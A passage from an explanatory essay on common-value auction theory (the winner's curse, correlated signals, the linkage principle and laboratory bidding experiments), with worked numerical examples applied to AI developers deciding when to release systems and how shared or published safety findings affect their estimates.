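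Whether more correlation makes the curse larger or smaller therefore depends on where the correlation comes from and what stays fixed as it increases. The next table starts from independent errors with τ² = σ² = 1, which gives the signals a correlation of 0.50. Each of the four changes raises the correlation to 0.75. The last column is again for a bidder with a signal of 1, before and after it beats one rival.

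| Case | Variance of private error | Variance of shared error | Average overestimate, 5 bidders | Expected value of the prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 | 0 | 1.16 | 0.50 → 0.27 |
| Half the existing error becomes shared | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.50 → 0.33 |
| A shared error comes on top | 1 | 2 | 1.16 | 0.25 → 0.12 |
| Signals become more accurate | 0.33 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.75 → 0.55 |
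| True values vary more (τ² = 3) | 1 | 0 | 1.16 | 0.75 → 0.36 |

If total error stays fixed while more of it becomes shared, the winner's average overestimate falls and each bidder remains as accurate as before. Changing only ρ in the √(1 − ρ) formula describes this case. If a shared error is added to the existing errors, ρ rises to 0.67, but σ also rises by exactly enough to keep the winner's average overestimate the same. Every bidder's signal becomes much less reliable. The winner's curse, measured as the fall in expected value, shrinks from 0.23 to 0.13, but only because the bidder had so little confidence in its signal to begin with.

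More accurate signals also move closer together, because they all move closer to the truth. In that case, a smaller overestimate does come with better information. If the true values vary more, the curse gets larger, and winning lowers the expected value by 0.39 instead of 0.23. A bidder that considers a wide range of values plausible gives its signal more weight, so it lowers its estimate further when it wins.

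*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes a related effect for a single decision maker who estimates the value of several options and chooses the one that looks best. The chosen option tends to be worth less than its estimate. With five options, independent true values and independent errors, all of variance 1, the average shortfall is 0.82. If half of the error variance is common to all the options, the shortfall falls to 0.47. If the errors are independent but the options are all equally valuable, it rises to 1.16, because the choice then depends only on error. A common-value auction resembles this last case, with one prize and several estimates of it.

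For AI developers, the same rise in agreement could have any of these causes. If five developers replaced half of their private testing with a common test, without changing their overall accuracy, the most optimistic of them would be less of an outlier. If a new kind of system made everyone's test results too favourable, the most optimistic developer would stand out as much as before, and all five would be more likely to be badly wrong. Better tests would reduce both problems. The correlation between the developers' estimates is 0.75 in each of these cases, but the expected value of a release ranges from 0.12 to 0.55 for a developer that has a signal of 1 and knows that one rival is less optimistic.

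## How far bidders should shade when their signals are affiliated

Bidders who share more of their errors learn less from winning, but whether they can safely bid closer to their signals depends on whose bid sets the price and on what they knew about the prize beforehand. Milgrom and Weber derive equilibrium bids for affiliated signals in both sealed-bid formats. In equilibrium, no bidder can gain by departing from the bidding rule while its rivals follow it.

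### The second-price auction

Let Y be the highest of the rivals' signals, and let

v(x, y) = E[V | X₁ = x, Y = y]

be the expected value of the prize to a bidder whose signal is x when the highest rival signal is y. In equilibrium, a bidder with signal x bids v(x, x), which is what the prize would be worth on average if the strongest rival had exactly the same signal.

The proof is short. Suppose that all the rivals follow this rule. If their highest signal is y, the price is v(y, y), and a bidder with signal x who wins makes an average profit of

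v(x, y) − v(y, y).

Affiliation ensures that v does not fall when its first argument rises, and Milgrom and Weber assume that it strictly rises. The profit is therefore positive if y is below x and negative if y is above x. The bidder wants to win exactly when its signal is the highest, and a bid of v(x, x) does this, so no other bid can do better.

A small change in a bid matters only when the best rival bid is almost equal to it, so an exact tie is the right case to consider even though it almost never happens. The bidder should therefore assume that its signal is only slightly higher than the best rival signal. This is less pessimistic than assuming only that all rival signals are lower.

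Consider two bidders in the shared-error model with μ = 0 and τ = σ = 1. The average of their signals has an error variance of (1 + ρ)/2, and V has a variance of 1, so the expected value of the prize given both signals is

(x₁ + x₂)/(3 + ρ).

If both signals equal x, this becomes 2x/(3 + ρ), so the equilibrium bid is 0.67x at ρ = 0, 0.57x at ρ = 0.5 and 0.51x at ρ = 0.9, and it approaches 0.5x as ρ nears 1. As ρ rises through these three values, a bidder with a signal of 1 shades by 0.33, 0.43 and then 0.49, while the bidder's winner's curse shrinks from 0.23 to 0.17 and then to 0.08.

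The bid falls as ρ rises because a matching signal from the rival adds less information. On its own, a signal of 1 implies an expected value of 0.50 at every ρ. With independent errors, the bidder expects its rival's signal to be only 0.50, so a rival signal of 1 would be good news from a separate source and would raise the expected value to 0.67. At ρ = 0.9, the bidder already expects a rival signal of 0.95, so learning that it is 1 would barely raise the expected value.

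The winner pays its rival's bid, so all these bids can reasonably be above 0.50 even though winning lowers the expected value of the prize. With independent errors, a bidder who wins with a signal of 1 gets a prize worth 0.27 on average and pays an average of −0.12. The average price is negative only because μ = 0 sets the value of an average prize at zero, and adding 10 to every value would add 10 to every price.

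For signals below average, more correlated errors raise the bid instead of lowering it. A bidder with a signal of −1 bids −0.67 when errors are independent and −0.51 at ρ = 0.9, because a second bad signal also confirms less when it comes from the same source. More correlated errors therefore move all the bids in this example towards the average.

### The first-price auction

In a first-price auction, a bidder's own bid sets the price, so it also needs a profit margin. Let F(y | x) be the probability that the highest rival signal is at most y, given one's own signal x, and let f(y | x) be the corresponding density. The equilibrium bid b(x) satisfies

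b′(x) = [v(x, x) − b(x)] · f(x | x)/F(x | x).

The equation sets the expected cost of bidding slightly more equal to the expected profit from the extra wins, which must hold at the best bid. Suppose that a bidder with signal x bids as though its signal were x + dx. It pays b′(x)dx more whenever it would have won anyway, which happens with probability F(x | x). It also now wins when the highest rival signal lies between x and x + dx, which happens with probability f(x | x)dx and brings a profit of v(x, x) − b(x).

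The ratio f/F measures how likely a rival is to be just behind, given that no rival is ahead. If it is high, a small cut in the bid would often lose the auction, so the bidder should shade only slightly.

The equation also needs a starting point, which is that a bidder with the lowest possible signal bids the full v(x, x) and makes no profit. If it bid more, it would lose money whenever it won, and if it bid less, it could gain by bidding slightly more. Every other bid is a weighted average of v(a, a) over the signals a up to the bidder's own, with more weight on nearby signals when close rivals are likely. Affiliation implies that a bidder with a higher signal considers a close rival more likely relative to a distant one, and Milgrom and Weber use this to show that the solution of the equation is the best bid.

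The equation is easy to solve for two bidders with an almost flat prior, meaning that τ is so large that they know practically nothing about the prize beforehand. Two equal signals then have an average of x, and v(x, x) = x. The rival's signal is equally likely to be above or below x, so F(x | x) = 1/2. The difference between the signals is normal with variance 2σ²(1 − ρ), so

f(x | x) = 1/[2√π σ√(1 − ρ)].

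Since no value of the prize is special, each bidder subtracts the same amount from any signal. The bid therefore rises one for one with the signal, b′(x) = 1, and the equation gives

x − b(x) = √π σ√(1 − ρ).

With σ = 1, shading is 1.77 at ρ = 0, 1.25 at ρ = 0.5 and 0.56 at ρ = 0.9. Thompson and Wright obtain the same result for independent errors. At ρ = 0 the winner overestimates the prize by 0.56 on average, so the remaining 1.21 is the winner's expected profit. Shading, overestimate and profit all shrink in proportion to √(1 − ρ), so in this auction a higher ρ justifies less shading.

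How much a bidder should subtract from its estimate also depends on what its rivals do. Thompson and Wright give an example with ten bidders and independent errors with a standard deviation of 15. If nine of them subtract 23.1, the average overestimate of the winner, the tenth should subtract 30.6, because it can win against rivals who shade so little only with an especially large error. If the nine subtract 31.1, the tenth should subtract only 23.6. The equilibrium lies in between, at 26.4. If half the error variance were shared, the equilibrium would be 18.7.

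### Why a smaller curse does not always justify a bolder bid

The two examples rest on different assumptions about prior knowledge, so the next table applies both price rules to the same case, a bidder with a signal of 1 facing one rival, with μ = 0 and τ = σ = 1.

| Error correlation ρ | Expected value after winning | Second-price bid | First-price bid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.27 | 0.67 | −0.29 |
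| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.57 | −0.09 |
| 0.9 | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.22 |

As ρ rises, the second-price bid falls and the first-price bid rises. The benchmark v(x, x), which is the same in both auctions, also falls. The first-price bid rises only because the margin below that benchmark shrinks from 0.96 to 0.30, not because the winner's curse is smaller. Bidders who share most of their errors have nearly equal signals, so each has a rival close behind it and must accept a smaller profit.

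These figures assume that shared error replaces private error and leaves each signal as accurate as before. If a shared error with a variance of 2 is added to the private errors instead, the second-price bid drops from 0.67x to 0.29x, although the winner's curse again shrinks. With an almost flat prior, first-price shading stays at 1.77 because it depends only on the private errors.

The size of the winner's curse alone is a poor guide to how cautious to be. A developer setting a release threshold isn't paying to outbid rivals, so it can't assume that it faces the pressure that makes bidders bolder in first-price auctions.

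### Adding more bidders

In a first-price auction, an extra bidder calls for a larger correction for the winner's curse but a smaller profit margin (the competition effect). Pinkse and Tan (2005), in *The Affiliation Effect in First-Price Auctions*, identify another influence on bids, which they call the affiliation effect. When signals are affiliated, winning suggests that the rivals were weaker than the bidder expected and that a lower bid would have beaten them.

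With normal errors and an almost flat prior, total shading is the reduction from x to v(x, x) plus the margin from v(x, x) to the bid. The table gives both parts in units of σ√(1 − ρ), using Thompson and Wright's formulas.

| Bidders | Reduction from signal to v(x, x) | Margin below v(x, x) | Total shading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 1.18 | 1.51 |
| 5 | 0.69 | 0.86 | 1.55 |
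| 10 | 1.11 | 0.65 | 1.76 |

Bids rise when a third bidder joins, but a bidder facing nine rivals shades almost exactly as much as one facing a single rival. This pattern depends on how the errors are distributed. Thompson and Wright find that if the errors are spread evenly over a fixed range, the two changes cancel and bidders subtract 1.73σ regardless of the number of bidders.

Affiliation makes the margin shrink more slowly as bidders are added. If every extra rival raised f/F by as much as the first one did, the margin with ten bidders would be 0.20, a ninth of the two-bidder margin of 1.77. It is 0.65 because a bidder who has beaten nine rivals has probably overestimated the prize by a lot, so most of the others' estimates are well below that bidder's own.

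An extra bidder can also lower the bid of someone with a low signal while raising the bid of someone with a high one. *On Bidding Markets* (Loyola, 2008) gives an example in which the prize is worth at least 1, very valuable prizes are rare, and each signal is a random fraction of the prize's value. When the number of bidders rises from two to three, a bidder with a signal of 1.4 lowers its bid from 1.44 to 1.41, while one with a signal of 3 raises its bid from 1.94 to 2.22. For the lower signal, Loyola calculates that the winner's curse lowers the bid at a rate of 0.082 per additional bidder, competition raises it at a rate of 0.041, and the affiliation effect is practically zero.

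### Falling bids without a winner's curse

Pinkse and Tan find that in a large class of private-value auctions, bids can fall when more bidders take part, even though private values leave no room for a winner's curse.

A small invented example shows how. Suppose that a market is equally likely to be weak or strong. In a weak market, each bidder's value for a licence is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and in a strong market anywhere between 0.9 and 1. Bidders know their own values but not the state of the market. A bidder with a value of 0.91 initially thinks there is a 91% chance that the market is strong. Its view after winning, and its equilibrium bid, depend on the number of bidders:

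| Bidders | Chance of a strong market after winning | Bid |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 52% | 0.69 |
| 3 | 11% | 0.64 |
| 4 | 1% | 0.69 |
| 5 | 0.1% | 0.73 |

In a strong market, a losing rival must have a value between 0.90 and 0.91, so the bidder has to bid high to beat it. But the bidder is unlikely to have the highest value in such a market, especially against two rivals. In the cases where it would win, the market is usually weak and its rivals' values are spread out below 0.91, so it can bid less against two rivals than against one. With four or five bidders, ordinary competition pushes bids back up.

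In a supplement to their paper, Pinkse and Tan prove that this recovery is general. Under some regularity conditions, when values depend on a common factor and are otherwise independent, bids rise with the number of bidders once there are enough of them. An extra rival never lowers the bid of a bidder with the highest possible value.

Lower bids don't necessarily mean a lower price for the seller, because each new bidder might have a high value. A bidder who joins n others has a 1/(n + 1) chance of having the highest value. Pinkse and Tan could not prove that this always outweighs the affiliation effect, but wrote that any counterexample "must be fairly extreme". Menicucci (2009), in *Competition May Reduce the Revenue in a First Price Auction*, then found a case in which the seller's expected revenue falls as bidders join.

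Adding bidders also raises revenue less when their values are nearly identical. In *Open vs. Sealed*, Adadurov, Barseghyan and colleagues (2026) simulated auctions in which traders compete to profit from the order of transactions on the Ethereum blockchain. With many bidders, revenue was highest at an intermediate correlation between their values and fell at higher correlations, because the highest values were no longer far above the rest.

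### What offshore bidders did

Bids can fall because of the affiliation effect or because bidders are allowing for the winner's curse, so bids alone cannot show whether bidders are allowing for the curse, although economists had often treated a fall as a sign that they were. Hendricks, Pinkse and Porter (2003), in *Empirical Implications of Equilibrium Bidding in First-Price, Symmetric, Common Value Auctions*, therefore compared bids on 1,260 tracts off Texas and Louisiana with what the tracts turned out to be worth. The bids date from 1954 to 1970, and the production records run to 1991.

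They measured the winner's curse directly. For each bid size, they took the average value of all tracts on which large companies bid that amount and subtracted the average value of the tracts those bids won. The difference averaged $2.73 million on tracts with up to six potential large bidders and $6.13 million on tracts with more, in 1982 dollars, which fits the theory's prediction that the winner's curse grows with the number of bidders.

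Most of the large companies appear to have allowed for the information in winning. On the more competitive tracts, they bid roughly a third of the average value of the tracts they won, and their bids were mostly consistent with the first-price equation. The data were inconsistent with a model in which companies ignored that information. On the less competitive tracts, however, the larger bids were too high for equilibrium, apparently because companies overestimated the tracts' value. Texaco was again an exception, since its bids were not even below the average value of the tracts it bid on.

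Typically, about six of these companies split the $12 million cost of a seismic survey covering some 50 tracts, and each then interpreted the shared data for itself, often very differently. Hendricks and colleagues nevertheless assume in their model that the companies' signals are independent once the value of the tract is fixed. They estimate the winner's curse from bids and outcomes, so the estimate does not rely on this assumption, but it cannot measure how much of the companies' error was shared.

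### An unknown number of rivals

The equilibria above require bidders to know how many rivals they face. *Bidding in Common-Value Auctions with an Unknown Number of Competitors* (Lauermann and Speit, 2023) drops this requirement for first-price auctions. In its model, the prize has either a high or a low value, and the number of bidders follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for a count of independent arrivals. The bidders' signals are independent given the prize's value, so the model does not cover shared errors.

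A winning bidder now learns something about the number of rivals as well as about their signals. A low bid is much more likely to win if hardly anyone else took part, and in that case winning is only weak evidence that the prize is worth little. Lauermann and Speit call this a "winner's blessing". In their numerical example, the prize is worth 1 or 0 with equal probability. The next table gives its expected value after a win, before accounting for the winner's own signal.

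| Winner's signal | Exactly nine rivals | Nine rivals on average |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest possible | 0.03 | 0.50 |
| Middle | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| Highest possible | 0.50 | 0.50 |

If a bidder with the lowest possible signal won against exactly nine rivals, it would know that all nine had equally low signals. If the number of rivals is uncertain, a bidder who wins with that signal probably had no rivals, and so learns nothing about the prize from winning. The winner's curse is then worst for bidders with middling signals.

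Because of this, a higher signal may not lead to a higher bid. In the example, an equilibrium in which bids rise with signals exists when bidders expect five rivals but not when they expect nine. Bidders with different signals instead make the same bid. A random draw decides ties, so a shared bid wins more often when few others have made it, which gives some protection against the winner's curse. If bids can take any value, there may be no equilibrium, because bidders with low signals compete to bid just below the shared bid. When bids must be in whole units, bidders with intermediate signals make the shared bid and those with low signals bid one unit less.

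The blessing depends on the assumption that the number of bidders is unrelated to the value of the prize. Hendricks and colleagues instead assume that oil companies study a tract closely only if a first survey looks promising. Winning with few active rivals is then bad news, because the others may have surveyed the tract and dropped out. A developer that finds nobody else preparing a similar release faces the same ambiguity, since its rivals may have no such system, or may have one and think it too dangerous.

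## What duplicated and public information do to bids and profits

Real bidders sometimes know which of their sources their rivals also have, unlike bidders in the shared-error model. Two oil companies may know that they bought the same survey, and everyone can read a report that the seller publishes. Because bidders can allow for sources they know are shared, these sources affect bids and profits differently from hidden errors.

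### Copied information

Suppose a new bidder joins a second-price auction for a common-value prize but knows nothing the existing bidders do not already know. Milgrom and Weber call such a bidder's signal a garbling. More exactly, let X₁ be the signal of one existing bidder and Y₁ the highest signal among their rivals. The newcomer's signal is a garbling of X₁ and Y₁ if someone who knew both could learn nothing more from it about the prize or the other signals. A copy of X₁ is a garbling, with or without added random noise.

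Theorem 7 in their paper states that if the existing bidders keep to their equilibrium bids, the newcomer has no strategy that earns a positive expected profit. Let Z be the highest existing signal, which is the larger of X₁ and Y₁. To win, the newcomer must pay v(Z, Z), the bid of the bidder with that signal. Even if it knew both X₁ and Y₁, it would value the prize at v(X₁, Y₁), which is at most v(Z, Z) because v never falls when one of its arguments rises.

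Suppose two bidders have independent errors, with μ = 0 and τ = σ = 1. If their signals are 1 and 0, they bid 0.67 and 0. A newcomer that had seen both signals would value the prize at 0.33 but would have to pay 0.67 to win it.

In this equilibrium the newcomer stays out, so the bidder it copied keeps its profit. In a first-price auction, by contrast, Milgrom and Weber report that a bidder must have an expected profit of zero if some rival also has its information. If two bidders have exactly the same information, each has a reason to outbid the other until no profit margin remains. If one of them knows something extra, only the less-informed bidder must have an expected profit of zero.

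The shared-error model approaches this result as ρ nears 1, because the winner's profit in the first-price example with an almost flat prior shrinks to zero. But bidders with the same data can have different signals. The oil companies that split the cost of a seismic survey each interpreted it separately, so their signals were not garblings of one another.

### Why privacy can matter more than accuracy

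Milgrom and Weber conclude that a bidder's profit seems to depend more on how private their information is than on how accurate it is. In their example, two bidders have the same estimate of the prize's value, and a third has a less informative but independent estimate. In a first-price auction, the two better-informed bidders earn nothing, while the third may profit.

An invented case puts numbers on this. A tract is worth X + Y, where X is equally likely to be $0 or $80 million and Y is equally likely to be $0 or $20 million, independently of X. The tract is worth $50 million on average, and X accounts for 94% of the variance in its value. The equilibrium of a first-price auction depends on who knows what:

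| Who knows what | Average profits ($ million) | Average price ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| A knows X, B knows nothing | A: 20, B: 0 | 30 |
| A and B both know X | A: 0, B: 0 | 50 |
| A and B both know X, C knows Y | A: 0, B: 0, C: 2.5 | 47.5 |

A earns $20 million on average from knowing X when nobody else knows it, and nothing when B knows it too. C's knowledge is much less useful for valuing the tract, but C still profits from it when X is low and Y is high. A and B bid cautiously when X is low, because if a low bid beats C, Y is probably low.

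When B knows nothing, it still has to bid. If it always stayed out, A could win with a token bid, and B could then profit by bidding slightly more. If B always bid the same amount, A would outbid it only for good tracts. In equilibrium, B randomizes so that its bids have the same distribution as A's.

Offshore oil is a real case of this. A drainage tract is next to a tract where a company has already found oil or gas. The owner of the neighbouring tract knows its own drilling results, while other companies have only seismic surveys and whatever production they can observe. In *An Empirical Study of an Auction with Asymmetric Information*, Hendricks and Porter compared 144 drainage tracts with 1,056 tracts in undrilled areas. The drainage tracts were worth more than twice as much on average but drew fewer bidders, 2.7 instead of 3.5. The neighbours' profits were about 44% of the value of the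 drainage tracts, while other companies roughly broke even. Those companies lost money on tracts where no neighbour bid, another case of the winner's curse, and made it back on tracts where a neighbour did.

The data fit the result on duplicated information less well. On the 74 drainage tracts with more than one neighbouring owner, the neighbours should have competed away most of their advantage, but profits were no lower than on tracts with a single neighbour. Sharing information eliminates profits only if those who share it compete, and more than one neighbour bid on only 17 of the 74 tracts. Hendricks and Porter suspect that the neighbours coordinated, which the law allowed them to do by forming a bidding consortium. *Auctions for Oil and Gas Leases with an Informed Bidder* (Hendricks, Porter and Wilson, 1994) therefore treats all the neighbours of a tract as one bidder. It finds that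 bids on 295 drainage tracts fit this model, and that above $4 million, where the government rarely rejected a bid, the highest neighbour bids and the highest outside bids had roughly the same distribution.

A bidder may also gain from letting rivals know that it is well informed. Milgrom and Weber (1982), in *The value of information in a sealed-bid auction*, study one bidder with private information and another with only public information. The informed bidder gains from gathering more information, and gains more by doing so openly than in secret. A likely reason is that a rival who knows about the research has more reason to fear overpaying if it wins, so it bids less.

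### The linkage principle

If copying information can eliminate a bidder's profit, a seller has a reason to give all bidders the same information. Milgrom and Weber prove that in first-price, second-price and English auctions, a seller who publishes what it knows will raise the average price or leave it unchanged. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences sees this result as a theoretical basis for supplying certificates of authenticity for art and test-drilling results for oil tracts.

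This reasoning is known as the linkage principle. Klemperer explains that the winner's surplus comes from its private information and shrinks when the price depends on information correlated with the winner's own. Suppose the seller publishes a report, S, equal to the true value plus an independent error with variance 1. With two bidders, independent errors and μ = 0, τ = σ = 1, a bidder with signal x bids 2x/3 without the report and x/2 + S/4 with it.

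A bidder whose signal is one unit higher expects both its rival's signal and the report to be half a unit higher. Without the report, it should expect its rival to bid 0.333 more. With the report, it should expect 0.375 more, because a good report also raises the rival's bid. A higher signal therefore adds more to the price a bidder expects to pay when there is a report. The winner's average profit falls from 0.38 to 0.28, and the price rises by the same amount.

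Publishing only part of the information, or only favourable information, earns the seller no more on average than always publishing all of it. Rational bidders who know that the seller withholds bad reports will treat silence as bad news. Milgrom and Weber's result assumes that the seller commits to a policy in advance and that bidders can believe its reports, for instance because an auction house has a reputation to protect.

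The price can rise without anyone knowing much more about the prize. The next table again has two bidders, but with ρ = 0.9. It compares publication of the shared source, V + C, with an independent report as accurate as one bidder's signal.

| What the seller publishes | Winner's average profit | Variance of V, given both signals and the report |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| An independent report | 0.06 | 0.33 |
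| The shared source | 0 | 0.47 |

Publishing the shared source eliminates the winner's profit, because each bidder's only remaining private information is its own error, which doesn't help estimate V. Both bidders then make the same bid, which is the best outcome for the seller. The uncertainty about V hardly changes, however, because the report contains the same error C that was already in both signals. The independent report reduces that uncertainty much more, although it raises the price much less.

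### When publication lowers the price

Publishing information can also lower the price. Jewitt (2004), in *Information in Auctions*, gives the example of a student seeking an academic job whose adviser may exaggerate. Each department has a private impression of how much. Without a reference letter, that impression is no help in judging the student, so all departments have the same estimate and competition pushes the salary up to it. Once the adviser circulates a letter, each department's impression helps it interpret the letter, so the departments have useful private information and the winner can profit from it.

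In a simple version where all variables are normal, the student's quality V and the letter's exaggeration E each have mean 0 and variance 1, and the letter reports V + E. Each of two departments observes E with an independent error of variance 1, and they bid for the student in a second-price auction. Without the letter, both bid 0 and the winner makes no profit. With the letter, the winner makes 0.28 on average, so the student's expected salary is 0.28 lower, even though the variance of V given everything the departments know falls from 1 to 0.25.

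This does not contradict the linkage principle, because the variables are not affiliated. An adviser who exaggerates more writes a better letter, which gives the department a reason to discount it. In their companion paper, Milgrom and Weber also find cases where publishing the seller's information lowers the price, apparently when it complements the informed bidder's information rather than replacing it. A published safety score might work the same way if developers had different private knowledge of how easily a model can score well without being safe.

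If bidders are risk-averse, partial information can increase the discount they demand for the remaining risk. Milgrom and Weber prove that information can lower these bidders' average willingness to pay unless they have constant absolute risk aversion, meaning that their dislike of a given gamble does not depend on how rich they are.

### What an exit reveals

In an English auction, bidders learn from one another without the seller's help. Milgrom and Weber analyse a version in which the price rises continuously, each bidder holds down a button to stay in, and a bidder who lets go cannot return. Everyone sees the price at which each rival leaves.

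At first, a bidder with signal x plans to stay in until the price reaches what the prize would be worth if every rival also had signal x. The bidder with the lowest signal leaves first, and its exit price reveals that signal to the others. They recalculate their exit prices using this signal, still assuming that the remaining rivals have signals equal to their own. This repeats until two bidders remain, who are then in effect in a second-price auction with better information from the earlier exits.

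The exits in an English auction act like a public report. In a second-price auction, the winner knows only that the losers had lower signals and must allow for some being much lower. In an English auction, it sees how low they were, which weakens the winner's curse and leads bidders to bid more on average. With three bidders and independent errors, the winner's average profit is 0.23 in a second-price auction and 0.21 in an English auction. At ρ = 0.9, the figures are 0.053 and 0.046. The seller gains slightly in both cases.

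Shared errors change what a bidder learns from a single rival's exit. Suppose a bidder with a signal of 1, which initially values the prize at 0.50, learns one rival's signal exactly. The expected value of the prize is then (x₁ + x₂)/(3 + ρ), ignoring anything the other bidders reveal.

| Error correlation ρ | Signal expected from the rival | Value if the rival's signal is 1 | Value if the rival's signal is 0 |
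|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.29 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.26 |

At ρ = 0.9, agreement adds as little here as it did in the second-price auction, but a rival signal of 0 lowers the bidder's estimate by 0.24, compared with 0.17 when errors are independent. Such a signal is much rarer when errors are correlated, because it is more than two standard deviations below what the bidder expected. Correlated errors therefore make a typical exit less informative, but not a surprising one.

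When signals are independent given V, the price in a large first-price auction can, under conditions that Milgrom and Weber describe, reveal V almost exactly even though no bidder knows it well. When signals share an error C, bids or exits can reveal at most V + C, however many there are. At ρ = 0.9, knowing V + C leaves V with a variance of 0.47, the same as when the shared source was published.

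### Safety findings and delays

Published safety findings could serve the same purpose for AI developers as the seller's report does for bidders. Suppose an outside institute publishes an independent finding, S, about a planned type of system, and it is as accurate as one developer's signal. With μ = 0 and τ = σ = 1, a developer's best estimate of the net value changes from Xᵢ/2 to (Xᵢ + S)/3, so each developer gives its own signal a third less weight. With five developers and independent errors, the gap between the most optimistic estimate and the average estimate narrows from 0.58 to 0.39.

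Each developer is now better informed, and the most optimistic one is less of an outlier, but any error in S affects all five estimates. If the finding is too favourable by one unit, that error raises every developer's estimate by 0.33. The calculation also assumes that S is truthful and that the developers weight it correctly. If their signals already reflect the finding, they will count it twice unless they allow for the overlap. The next section covers experiments on whether people allow for such overlap and on how bidders respond to public information.

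A delay resembles an exit but is harder to interpret, because an exit price reveals a bidder's exact signal, while a delay shows at most that a developer's signal is below its release threshold. Suppose a developer with a signal of 1 sees a rival delay and knows that the rival releases whenever the rival's signal is above 0. The developer's estimate falls from 0.50 to 0.06 if their errors are independent, and to 0.22 if the errors have a correlation of ρ = 0.9. The probability of the delay is 34% with independent errors but only 2% with ρ = 0.9, so a delay by a rival that relies on nearly the same evidence should surprise the developer.

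In practice, the developer would also have to judge why the rival had delayed, since the rival might be short of computing power or waiting for a better moment to launch. OpenAI's reported restriction of GPT-5.6 at the US administration's request may reveal more about the administration's estimate than about OpenAI's. A developer can also reverse a delay, unlike a bidder who has let go of the button. If most delays are unrelated to risk, a rational developer should react to them much less than these figures suggest.

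The linkage principle does not give developers a reason to publish. In an auction, the seller publishes because it collects the higher price. The release of an AI system has no such seller, and a developer that discloses its own findings is more like a bidder who shows its signal to its rivals. A higher price also would not measure safety. Bidders learned almost nothing about V from the shared source, which raised the price, and a lot from the reference letter, which lowered it.

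The profit result implies that developers mainly have reason to seek private commercial information. Knowledge of customers' demand or its own costs can earn a developer money as long as its rivals lack it. Knowledge of risk can do so only to the extent that the developer expects to bear the harm itself, for example through lawsuits or lost customers. An oil company that overestimates a tract's value bears the loss, but much of the harm from a dangerous AI system could fall on other people. Even where independent risk research is profitable, in the auction model the developer has a reason to keep the results to itself, although other developers could make better decisions with them.

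## Whether people and AI models correct for the curse and for shared information

The equilibrium results assume that bidders draw the right conclusions from winning and from what their rivals know. Economists have tested this assumption in laboratories since the 1980s. The experimenter knows exactly what the prize is worth, so they can tell whether a bidder has overpaid much more easily than they could with offshore leases.

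### Kagel and Levin's auctions

In the design that John Kagel and Dan Levin introduced in 1986, a computer draws the value of the prize from a known range. Each bidder gets a signal that is equally likely to lie anywhere within ε of that value. Bidders know ε, which ranged from $6 to $30 in the experiments Kagel surveys. The errors in the signals are independent, so the design tests for the winner's curse without any shared error. After each first-price auction, everyone sees all the bids, all the signals and the true value.

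Away from the ends of the range, a bidder who holds the highest of n signals should expect the prize to be worth

x − ε(n − 1)/(n + 1).

With ε = $30, this is $18 below the signal for four bidders and $22.50 below for seven. A bidder who bids x − ε cannot lose money, and the experimenters calculated this bid for every bidder.

Beginners lost money anyway. Over the first nine auctions in 11 sessions, the winner lost an average of $2.57, while equilibrium bidding would have earned $1.90. About 82% of winning bids were higher than the prize's average value when a bidder has the highest signal, and 41% of participants eventually went bankrupt.

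Kagel and Levin then studied people who had already taken part in at least one such session:

| | 3–4 bidders | 6–7 bidders |
|---|---|---|
| Average profit per auction | $4.32 | −$0.54 |
| Average profit in equilibrium | $7.48 | $4.82 |
| Winning bids above the prize's expected value given the highest signal | 19% | 54% |

These bidders had learned to make money in small groups, but they lost money again in larger ones. They bid more when they faced more rivals, although equilibrium bids fall as the number of rivals rises. They seem to have learned how much to bid in a familiar setting without learning why that amount worked.

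Publishing information also had different effects in small and large groups. Kagel and Levin announced the lowest of the bidders' signals, which should raise the average price according to the linkage principle. In small groups the price rose by 38% of the predicted amount. In large groups it fell by $1.79 instead of rising by the predicted $1.78. Unlike a rational bidder, a naive bidder has not already allowed for the possibility that its rivals have low signals, so the announcement warns it that the item may be worth less than it thought. A published finding can therefore lower prices simply because bidders had been too optimistic without it.

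Two findings count against the objection that participants gambled on high bids because they could not lose more than their starting cash. Overbidding was worse in large groups, although the limit on losses would encourage high bids most in small groups, where a higher bid is more likely to win. Lind and Plott also found a winner's curse in a version of the experiment that nearly eliminated bankruptcies.

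Bidders improve slowly with experience. People who had been through several sessions rarely bid more than the prize was worth on average to a winner. But in one set of auctions with ε = $18, they still earned only $3.37 of a possible $6.77 with four bidders and $0.76 of $3.86 with seven. Professional experience may not carry over to the laboratory, where construction managers who bid for contracts in their jobs did no better than students. Cohen and Li (2026) suggest in *Cursed Rationalizability* that the managers relied on rules of thumb at work and did not apply them in an unfamiliar setting.

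Kagel and Levin also thought that an obvious danger might make beginners more careful. In a later experiment, they told participants that one bidder in each auction knew the exact value of the prize. Anyone who outbids such an insider has probably paid too much. The other bidders were no more cautious than in ordinary auctions. With ε = $6, those who won lost an average of $1.68 in auctions with four bidders and $3.68 in auctions with seven.

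### Cursed equilibrium

Eyster and Rabin (2005), in *Cursed Equilibrium*, built a general theory of this mistake. In their model, players correctly predict how often others will take each action but underestimate how much those actions depend on the others' private information. The parameter χ measures the mistake, from 0 for a fully rational player to 1 for a player who sees no connection between other players' actions and their information.

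In their example, a used car costs $1,000. It is equally likely to be a lemon, worth nothing to anyone, or a good car, worth $3,000 to the buyer and $2,000 to the seller. The seller knows which it is and will sell only a lemon at that price, so a rational buyer refuses. A buyer with parameter χ thinks a car on offer has a χ/2 chance of being good and so values it at $1,500χ. If χ is above 2/3, the buyer accepts and always gets a lemon.

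Eyster and Rabin report that any χ between 0 and 0.6 fits the experiments they analyse better than full rationality does, except in one condition of one experiment. The theory also predicts that people will infer too little from silence. For example, partly cursed voters do not assume the worst about a politician who reveals nothing, and data from a related experiment support this prediction. A seller who hides bad reports may therefore do better against real bidders than against rational ones.

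A two-bidder experiment by Avery and Kagel gives an unusually clear comparison. Two signals, x and y, are independent and equally likely to take any value between 1 and 4, and the prize is worth x + y. The bidders compete in a second-price auction. In equilibrium, a bidder with signal x assumes that the rival has the same signal and bids 2x. A fully cursed bidder assumes that the rival's signal is average whatever the outcome of the auction, and bids x + 2.5. Cohen and Li compare both rules with the ones that Avery and Kagel estimated from the bids:

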